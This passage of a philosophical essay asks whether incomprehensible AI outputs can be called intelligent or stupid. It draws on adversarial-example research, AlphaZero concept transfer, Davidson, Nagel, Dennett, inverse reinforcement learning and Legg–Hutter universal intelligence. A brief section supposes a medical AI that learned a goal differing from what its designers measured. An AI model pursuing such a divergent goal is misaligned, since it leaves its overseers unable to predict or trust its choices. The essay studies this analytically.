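The classifiers had learned something true about cats from pictures in which people could see no cats. Ilyas and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two properties of a *feature*, meaning anything about a picture that a program can measure as a number. In a task with two categories, each picture *x* has a correct label *y* of +1 or −1. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is also robust if that average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every picture. Pointed ears would be a robust feature. Other features are useful but not robust, and the team thinks classifiers rely on them heavily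 because training rewards only accuracy, which gives a tail no advantage over any other equally predictive pattern.

This is probably the best evidence that an apparently stupid error can reflect a real pattern. The classifier was still wrong to call the altered dog a cat. It used a pattern that works on normal pictures but that someone had deliberately reversed in this one. The machine failed and human perception fell short in the same case, so machine failure and human limits are not always competing explanations for a response we can't understand.

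Other researchers soon challenged parts of the explanation. Gabriel Goh found that the altered pictures with random labels also leaked a little information through robust features, which would account for a small part of the 63.3%. The version with the fixed rule is less open to this objection, because its robust features point to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that used no predictive features, and new classifiers could not learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say their findings don't rule out other causes. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to be bugs.

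It's also unclear what the hidden patterns are. Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that they are useful for labelling new pictures and suggests that people may miss them because of limited eyesight, or because they can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. If eyesight is the reason, the limit is one of perception, which instruments can often overcome. Buckner also describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images. They did well above chance on most images, so the machine's errors were partly predictable to them.

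A pattern can also predict the label "cat" without having much to do with cats. The skin-tumour classifier that relied on rulers had found a predictive pattern, but the pattern had more to do with how doctors photographed tumours than with the tumours. The test pictures in CIFAR-10 come from the same collection as the training pictures, so a high score on them can't rule out a pattern that comes mostly from how the pictures were taken or chosen.

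Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to networks representing more features than they have neurons. Any rival account still has to explain how classifiers learned to recognise normal pictures from training images whose labels looked wrong.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

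If machines contain knowledge that people lack, people should sometimes be able to learn it from them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero used and humans did not, and then to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a given position and compared it with one it had judged to be clearly worse. At each step, the state of one layer of AlphaZero's network is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, that would separate the two continuations. If *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's state at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> its state at the same step of the worse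 one, the condition is

*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*.

Each candidate concept was a *v* with as few non-zero entries as possible, so that it would capture a single idea. Where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers then used two filters to remove most of the concepts that were useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another AI system on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that system improved at similar positions, which it should not do if *v* were random. To test for novelty, they compared the network's states on positions from AlphaZero's games with its states on positions from grandmasters' games, and kept only concepts that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games.

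One of the surviving examples shows what such a concept can look like. White's strongest pieces are near a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying them.

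The grandmasters therefore learned from examples. They first looked for the best moves in a set of positions, then studied what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried again on new positions. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before. The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

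The evidence is encouraging but thin. Four people are a very small sample, and they may have improved for other reasons, such as getting used to the kind of puzzle or picking up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The obvious check would have been to show other grandmasters strong AlphaZero moves that did not illustrate the concepts. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a comparison with randomly chosen positions for the AI student but none for the grandmasters.

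Success also meant agreeing with AlphaZero, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human. In a field where the machine has not been shown to outperform experts, the same procedure might teach them to copy its mistakes.

The study provides little evidence about the strong version of the claim. The first filter removed concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, and the students were among the people most likely to succeed. If AlphaZero has concepts that no human could learn, this procedure would probably have missed them. But the experiment gives some support to the idea that people can extend their limits, even when nobody can state the lesson in words. Schut and colleagues suspect that players develop habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies similar ideas more freely, and habits are easier to change than the basic design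 of a mind.

### Why incomprehensible does not mean superior

Even if the strong version is true and the best reasoning is often beyond us, it doesn't follow that reasoning beyond us is likely to be good. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article for the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice playing against it, although the novice can be sure that it won't knock the board over.

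The usual cause is that the agent is smarter, and an observer may still be able to predict that it will win (a state known as Vingean uncertainty). But Yudkowsky says there are other possible causes, such as an AI searching among options that people find hard to think about, even while it is "less competent overall than a human". He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be read this way. Yampolskiy quotes the same passage in a companion paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

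Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which people wouldn't recognise a good strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not realise that it could cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. They couldn't tell that sketch apart from one of pipes and boxes that did nothing.

Yampolskiy's argument about compression implies the same conclusion, though he doesn't draw it. If explaining something means finding a shorter description that loses nothing, then random outputs are the hardest to explain. A program that picked its chess moves at random would be harder to explain than AlphaZero, but it would lose to almost anyone.

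## The case that "intelligent" loses its meaning

People who blame the machine and people who blame human limits both assume that an unexplained response either has a good reason behind it or doesn't. People who give the third answer doubt this. If nobody can make sense of a response, "intelligent" and "stupid" may have nothing to describe.

That doubt covers both the claim that the response means nothing and the claim that calling it intelligent or stupid tells us nothing about it. Either could be true without the other. AlphaGo's move 37 has no meaning in the way a sentence does, yet Go players can correctly call it a good move. Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, is the opposite case. Scholars can recognise numerals on its clay tablets, and hardly anyone doubts that the other signs mean something, but nobody can say whether the person who wrote a given tablet was clever.

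The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined an extreme case in his 1961 novel *Solaris*. Scientists spend generations studying an ocean that covers a whole planet and forms enormous structures on its surface, but they never learn what any of it means. The London Review of Books' *My Year of Reading Lemmishly* describes the novel's subject as the impossibility of meaningful contact between alien species. If one scientist called the ocean a genius and another called it an idiot, it isn't clear, on the third view, that they would be disagreeing about anything.

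### Davidson's argument

The best-known argument for something like this view is about people and predates modern AI. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that other people or other periods might have concepts so unlike ours that their beliefs had no counterparts among ours. He linked having a set of concepts to having a language. People who speak different languages may still share concepts, if someone could translate between the languages. Completely alien concepts would therefore need a language that nobody could translate into ours.

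One quick reply is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't language. Davidson thought this was true, but he wanted to argue for it rather than simply define language as whatever we can translate. His argument goes roughly as follows.

He began with the connection between speech and thought. To treat a noise as an assertion, a listener must attribute beliefs and intentions to the speaker, including the intention to present himself as believing something. It is hard to see how anyone could identify such detailed beliefs without translating the speaker's words. We therefore recognise complex thoughts and speech together, by interpreting them.

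Next, he asked whether we could recognise a language without translating it. Some philosophers had suggested that a language is whatever organises the world or fits experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by picking out things in it, and we could recognise that it was doing so only if we picked out many of the same things. As for fitting experience, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien set of concepts would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

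Davidson doubted that we understand this combination. He relied on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to produce, for every sentence *s*, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If this is our best account of how truth applies to sentences, and it relies on translation, then we have little idea what an untranslatable truth would be.

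Finally, Davidson considered languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats.) He may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. We can tell because we already know a lot about his beliefs. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language lacks this knowledge too, and she can't work out either the speaker's beliefs or the meaning of his sentences without already knowing the other.

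She can begin to understand him only by assuming that he is mostly right and matching his sentences with whatever she can see to be true when he accepts them. This is the *principle of charity*. Davidson writes that charity "is not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. He adds that we can't conclude that everyone shares the same concepts either, because that claim would make no more sense than its opposite.

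### An unreadable answer from a machine

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system how to strengthen a bridge and gets three pages of invented words and symbols. To treat them as an answer, she would have to match some of them with things like loads and steel, which would require assuming that the system was mostly right about bridges. If no matching works better than any other, the pages give her no evidence of thought.

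The engineer has no more reason to call the pages stupid than to call them brilliant. A stupid answer gets something wrong, and she hasn't found a claim about the bridge in the pages. Davidson writes that until an interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with her own, "there are no mistakes to make". This point is probably the strongest support for the third answer, because it counts against both of the others. The engineer can still say that the system failed to give her anything useful, but that is a judgment about what she needed, and it would be true even if the pages were brilliant.

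However, the argument applies to fewer cases than it might seem to, because an unreadable response often comes from a system that has also produced many readable ones. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of local failures of translation when most of the surrounding translation succeeds. If the same system had answered the engineer's last forty questions in good English, she could reasonably call the three pages a malfunction, as she might if a colleague suddenly started talking gibberish.

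People can observe that every attempt to interpret a text has failed so far, but not that the text is impossible to interpret. Scholars could not read the Linear B script for about half a century, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952 and found that it recorded an early form of Greek. They had good reason to think it was writing long before that, because people had made the tablets and evidently used them to keep accounts. There is less evidence of this kind for a machine's text, and most of it comes from the people who built the machine.

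Assuming that every strange response has a good reason would also misuse the principle of charity. The principle applies to a speaker's beliefs as a whole, and Davidson leaves room for errors that we can explain. The people in Kasparov's camp who reportedly thought Deep Blue made its rook move because it had calculated a distant checkmate were applying charity to a single move. They could have suspected a bug and still thought highly of the program's chess.

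### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), calling his position a form of idealism, meaning that it makes what exists depend on what minds like ours can grasp. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the disputed thesis roughly as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then one of us could conceive that it exists. "One of us" means someone whose mental abilities are not much better or worse than Nagel's own. According to *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel accepts that there are things we can't know with our current understanding, but sees no reason to limit reality to what we can understand.

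Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and count, but they could never understand general relativity, which would still be true. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, he would be right, even if another told him, as Davidson would, that the idea made no sense. Nagel argues that we may be in the same position.

Comparing us to the nine-year-olds works better than comparing us to animals that can't learn calculus, because the nine-year-olds, unlike animals, can ask whether they are missing anything, and adults understand the question.

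Adults know that the nine-year-olds are missing something because adults understand both the children's language and the physics. If we are the ones with the limited minds, however, we may not know of anyone who understands both our language and what we are missing.

Davidson had considered a similar case. Suppose we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson doubts that the Saturnians could assure us that Plutonian was a language. If they told us they were translating it, we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

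Nagel's general claim doesn't depend on a third party. Without any adults in the story, light would still bend around the sun and the nine-year-old's guess would still be true. It would be odd if the guess made sense only once an adult confirmed it. Davidson could reply that he was talking about languages and beliefs, and never denied that the world is independent of us. But that only partly answers the objection, because a physics textbook that somehow reached the nine-year-olds would be largely true and, for them, untranslatable, which is the combination he said we couldn't make sense of.

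Nagel's argument is much less useful for judging a particular response. The nine-year-olds couldn't tell a page of Einstein's equations from a page of meaningless symbols in the same style just by reading them. They would need other evidence, such as whether people could use one of the pages to predict eclipses. So Nagel has a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing could be both meaningful and beyond us, but he gives no reason to think that the engineer's three pages are an example.

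A second AI system might translate the first one's unreadable text. Davidson's worry about the Saturnians would apply, but people could test the translator on languages they knew, then check whether its translations of the unreadable text helped them predict what the first system did next. The second test would be more informative, because a translator could pass the first and still produce made-up translations of the unreadable text.

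### Dennett on prediction

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that something really does have beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour, in enough variety, by treating it as a rational agent. To do this, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. He also describes two other ways of predicting what something will do. We can use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or we can assume that it will work as designed, as people do with an alarm clock.

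Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that this would make almost anything a believer. Someone could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But everyone already knew that, so attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds nothing. Attributing them to a chess player does help with prediction. Most positions allow many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen have anything to be said for them. Assuming that the opponent wants to win and can see the board rules out most of the others. We choose whether to take the intentional stance, but he says the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

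This gives the word "intelligent" some content even when nobody can see the reason for a response. A spectator who credited AlphaGo with a good reason for move 37 was in effect predicting that the move would turn out well, as it did. When Kasparov resigned the second game against Deep Blue, he assumed that the machine had calculated too far ahead to allow a draw. He was wrong, but he could be wrong only because the assumption meant something. The theory that the rook move was a trick to make him overconfident is more like the beliefs attributed to the lectern, unless its proponent can use it to predict what the machine will do next.

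Even the ocean in *Solaris* partly passes this test. It adjusts space and time to correct its planet's orbit, as the Polish magazine Przekrój notes. A scientist who assumed it wanted a stable orbit could predict that it would counteract disturbances, even if nobody knew what its structures were for.

In a later paper, *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) goes further and asks what makes a pattern real. He starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, a shorter description can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. He says that a pattern is real if some description is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different senses or interests could see patterns that we miss.

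His most relevant example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on how many of their neighbours are on. People have shown that the grid could in principle contain a working computer, which could play chess against itself. The computer would take up so many cells that an observer far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. An observer who had no idea that the haze was playing chess would probably learn nothing by staring at it, but one who guessed correctly could predict the next move from the position on the board, without calculating what trillions of cells would do over hundreds of thousands of steps.

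For Dennett, then, beliefs and aims could explain a machine's behaviour even if no human ever worked out what they were. This is a serious problem for the third answer, which tends to treat a claim that nobody can support as meaningless. If the engineer calls her three pages intelligent, she could be claiming that some account of the system's beliefs and aims would make sense of the pages and predict what the system does next. That would still be a claim about the system, even if she had no evidence for it.

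A pattern isn't enough to make a response intelligent, though. A page that repeats one word five hundred times has a very short description, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. The pattern has to involve beliefs and aims, which is harder to establish. A hidden pattern is also hard to rule out, because there is no general method for proving that a long string has no shorter description. Someone can therefore keep claiming indefinitely that a baffling text has one.

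In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running. Both think the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If he is right, "mistake" can lose its meaning for a particular output even when people can predict the machine's behaviour perfectly. This seems unlikely for Deep Blue's rook move, since its engineers had written the program and found the bug. It is more plausible for a system that nobody designed in that much detail.

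*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that words like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, so it is a mistake to demand a definition that would settle their use in every possible situation. "Intelligent" may well be similar. If so, we don't have to stop using it for chess programs just because it is unclear whether it applies to the ocean in *Solaris*.

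### Could an AI have thoughts that humans don't share?

Dennett's test shows how someone might have grounds to credit a system with beliefs without being able to say what they are. The beliefs might be ordinary ones that nobody has identified, or they might involve concepts that no human has. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have looked at the second possibility. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that existing theories of what gives words and thoughts their meaning depend too heavily on details of human life, and they try to adapt those theories to AI. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider the more radical option that an AI's outputs could have *alien content*, meanings that no human sentence expresses.

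The first example is a program that searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It might identify a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent period of high pressure. We would know that the program was sorting things into a category but might have no word or phrase for it.

Cappelen and Dever's second example is a map-making program that is free to redesign its own methods. Its maps might use a strange geometry, or mix distances with dates and political relations, until nobody recognised them as maps. They add that familiar words in a program's output may not have their usual meanings. If a program prints "Lucie is high risk", we need an argument to show that the sentence means what it would mean if a bank clerk wrote it.

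They give two replies to Davidson's view that translation would always be possible. First, we might recognise an activity as intelligent, for example because it sorted objects into groups, and still find that none of our categories matched those groups. Second, and more important in their view, Davidson's method may not apply to AI. The method involves looking for things like beliefs and desires, and the AI systems we know may have nothing like desires and only rough analogues of beliefs.

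The first reply challenges Davidson less than it seems to. He accepts that one language may have words with no equivalent in another, as long as the two have enough else in common to show where they differ. The program that studies lifespans meets this condition, because we would still share with it the patients, the birds and the weather. The incomprehensible maps are a better counterexample, but it's hard to see how we would know they were maps unless they helped someone find their way or we relied on what the program was built to do.

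The second reply could even help the other side. If a system has no beliefs or desires, Davidson might conclude that its outputs mean nothing, rather than something alien. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we might interpret AI systems through their relation to us, since people make them to serve human desires. That might give the outputs meaning, but it would also make the meaning less alien. Cappelen and Dever claim only that alien content is possible, and they give no actual system as an example. When they discuss GPT-3, an early large language model, they add "if it means anything by its outputs".

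They also think people could often communicate with a system that had alien content, at least in a loose sense. One way is to find the nearest human equivalent. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing it, so "I am in pain" isn't an exact translation, but good enough for most purposes. The other is to learn the new concept, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may have done.

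The rules that o3 and Claude gave for the ConceptARC puzzles were odd, but plain English was enough to express them. They show that a response can look alien until someone finds an ordinary description of it. We can't use them to judge how common alien content is, because the models had to state their rules in words.

Lem imagined a different problem in "A History of Bitic Literature", a piece in his book *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973). It introduces an imaginary study of "bitic" literature, meaning works whose real author isn't human. The blog post *A History of Bitic Literature* retells an episode in which a machine translating Dostoevsky finds a gap in his work and fills it with a novel he could have written, which people can read. *Stanislaw Lem's Bitistics*, by the blogger lacker, describes how the machines' language later becomes stranger, with sentences such as "The best in n-dighunk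 begins to creep into n-t-synclusdoche." New machines called retrolinters translate it back for humans. Eventually, translation is still possible in theory, but reading the result would take longer than a human life.

Davidson's argument gives no reason to dismiss these last texts, because a translation exists. They also don't need to contain alien concepts, since every sentence of the translation might be clear. A reader could spend her whole life checking passages, understand every one she read, and never learn what the whole work was about.

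## Whether behaviour alone can show intelligence or stupidity

Even a response that needs no translation can leave observers unsure whether it was clever. A chess move is good or bad only in relation to the player's aim, and observers may have to work out the aim from the moves. Someone who loses may have played badly while trying to win, or may have lost on purpose through skilful play. Davidson's interpreter faces a similar problem, having to work out both what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean from the same utterances.

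*Non-identifiability* means that the available data fit several incompatible explanations equally well. More data often helps. For example, renumbering the colours in a ConceptARC puzzle would have distinguished o3's odd rule from the intended one. But two mathematical results show that some questions about intelligence would stay open even if observers knew what a machine would do in every possible situation.

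### A machine that always presses left

Imagine a machine that has two buttons and always presses the left one. At least three explanations fit.

| What the machine wants | How it chooses | What that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| To press left | It picks the best option for its aim | Perfectly rational |
| To press right | It picks the worst option for its aim | Perfectly irrational |
| Nothing | It presses left whatever its aim | Indifferent |

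Watching the machine for another year wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict that it will go on pressing left.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; published at NeurIPS in 2018) that the same thing happens with any behaviour. The paper is about computers that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies equally well to people watching a computer.

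They describe an agent's behaviour as a *policy*, π, which gives an action for every situation. A *reward function*, *R*, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants it. A *planner*, *p*, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

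*p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes one line, since *p* can ignore *R* and always produce π. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal.

The three explanations of the button machine also have general versions. In the first, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. On this account, Deep Blue's rook move was a perfect choice, because moving the rook to d1 was the only action rewarded in that position. The second reverses both the planner and the reward function, so the agent always takes the action with the lowest reward. In the third, the planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is 0 for everything.

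These explanations are contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the winning cards. These aims are opposites, but a sensible person could make the same call for either.

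In practice, we might find out which it was by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that when we interpret other people, we already assume a great deal about what they want and how they think.

### Why the simplest explanation may not be the sensible one

It seems simpler to suppose that the button machine wants to press left than that it wants to press right and always gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring simplicity as *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

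A brief instruction to apply the planner to the reward function in the shortest explanation of an agent's behaviour produces the agent's policy. Another brief instruction turns that policy into one of the contrived explanations, for example by writing a reward function that gives 1 for following it. Each contrived explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing an explanation also adds little length. If a sensible explanation of a grandmaster's play is that she wants to win and is good at it, the explanation that she wants to lose and is hopeless at it needs only a slightly longer program.

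Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much longer than the contrived ones. They argue that it would have to include many details of human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and can change their minds when the questions are asked in a different order.

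These points show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that it is longer than its rivals. If the brain contains something like goals and a way of pursuing them, describing those may be the shortest way to reproduce a person's behaviour. The contrived explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to reproduce the same behaviour and add something. Even a small difference could matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

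Simplicity might therefore favour the sensible explanation, but such small differences in length depend on the programming language. Most languages make it easy to write "choose the best option". If a language instead had a short command for choosing the worst option and had to define the best as its opposite, the reversed explanation might be shorter.

Other ways of measuring simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that much the same problem arises if the measure also includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three contrived explanations, but not mixtures of them.

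### What assumptions about rationality can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

Later work has examined how much an observer can recover under an assumption of this kind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) fixes a model of how an agent turns rewards into behaviour, so the observer can narrow the possible reward functions down to those that would all produce the same policy under that model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this approach with Armstrong and Mindermann's, in which the observer has to learn the model and the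 rewards at the same time.

Suppose a less predictable machine presses left 73% of the time. A common assumption is that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*R*</sup>, where β measures how reliably it picks what it prefers. In that case,

β · (*R*<sub>left</sub> − *R*<sub>right</sub>) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

If β is positive, the machine prefers left, but the observer still can't tell whether it has a weak preference and chooses carefully, or a strong preference and chooses carelessly. If β could be negative, the machine might prefer right and tend to choose against its preference, which is the original problem again.

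In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it, and that it always chooses what it expects to work best. They ask what we can then infer about its choices in a new setting.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI must then treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the illness fit everything observers have seen. According to one, B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. According to the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Observers can't tell which model the AI relies on, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

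Before seeing any behaviour, observers know only that the AI's estimate of B's success rate minus its estimate of A's lies between −1 and 1. Observing its behaviour still narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the AI has learned a slightly different goal from the one its designers measured. If a result that is good by the designers' measure is also good by the AI's at least 90% of the time, the range widens only to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the two goals could be related in any way, the range returns to −1 to 1, and behaviour gives no information about what the AI will do in the new setting.

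Assumptions about goals can therefore be fairly loose and still be useful. But Bellot and colleagues predict what the agent will do by assuming that it is competent. An observer who wants to know whether a baffling response was stupid can't make that assumption.

### Measuring intelligence across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided having to guess an agent's goal by giving it one. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step, the agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The button machine would do well in environments that reward pressing left and badly in those that reward pressing right.

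They define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> · *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where

- Υ(π) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
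- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign Σ means that the formula adds up a term for each of them.
- *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. The program that describes it has to run on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.

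Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think a preference for simple hypotheses is part of being intelligent.

Surprisingly, Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can play only chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that tries various actions and keeps a table of which ones led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter think this is correct, because they want to measure general ability.

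Their score also applies to an agent as a whole, not to any single response. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks you "Yes or No?" about each. He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. Anyone sensible would say yes to the 13th note, but if you do, he will shoot you. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent answer was still yes, and the score allows for this by averaging over many environments.

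Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in every case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names this as the main difficulty with Υ but still presents Υ as a formal definition of machine intelligence. The agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI, isn't computable either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence, but someone has to choose the reference machine.

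### How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. If a program can translate between two machines, switching between them changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of the translator.

The choice of machine is mostly harmless if the aim is to predict a sequence of symbols. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the probabilities two machines assign to any sequence stay within a constant factor of each other. A predictor with odd initial expectations still sees each new symbol and can correct itself. An agent has a harder time, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly expects an action to be disastrous, it may avoid that action and never discover the mistake.

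The weights also affect an agent's score directly. Suppose only two environments matter, one that gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that always presses left and another that gives the same reward to an agent that always presses right. If the first takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 5, the agent that always presses left scores 1/8 and the one that always presses right scores 1/32. On a reference machine that swaps the two lengths, the ranking reverses.

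In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call a set of weights a *universal prior* if it gives every computable environment some weight, however small. They call the resulting weighted combination of environments a *universal mixture*, ξ. They prove that anyone can take a universal mixture, add as much weight as they like to a single computable environment, reduce the other weights to make room, and still have a universal mixture. This was partly a criticism of Hutter's own work, since he had helped to devise both the measure and AIXI.

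For example, someone could give 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. Any agent that starts with the first action scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the second scores below 0.001, however well or badly it would do in other environments.

Leike and Hutter write Υ<sub>ξ</sub> for the intelligence score under the mixture ξ, and prove three results for every ε > 0, however small:

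- "AIXI is Stupid for Some Υ". For any AIXI that is optimal under ξ, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which it scores at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- "Some AIXIs are Stupid". For any ξ, there is a ξ′ such that an AIXI built to be optimal under ξ′ scores within ε of the minimum under ξ.
- "Computable Policies can be Smart". For any computable policy π, there is a ξ′ under which π scores within ε of the maximum.

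To prove the first, they look at AIXI's opening action and put nearly all the weight on an environment that sends AIXI to hell for taking it.

The other two proofs use a *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The prior gives most of its weight to this environment and the rest to ξ. An AIXI with this prior follows π unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows π, it never learns that departing would go unpunished, because its observations are the same whether the punishment is real or not.

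If a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate a policy π that is terrible by the original measure, AIXI will be terrible by that measure too. AIXI is optimal under its own prior, so any policy it imitates closely enough must be nearly optimal under that prior. Even doing nothing can score within ε of the maximum under such a prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as an example of how AIXI can fail.

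Removing the weights doesn't help. We might call one agent better than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that no agent is better than any other by this standard, because whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other for it.

### Ruling out contrived machines

One could object that nobody would choose a reference machine that includes a threat of eternal punishment for pressing the wrong button. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what makes a machine natural.

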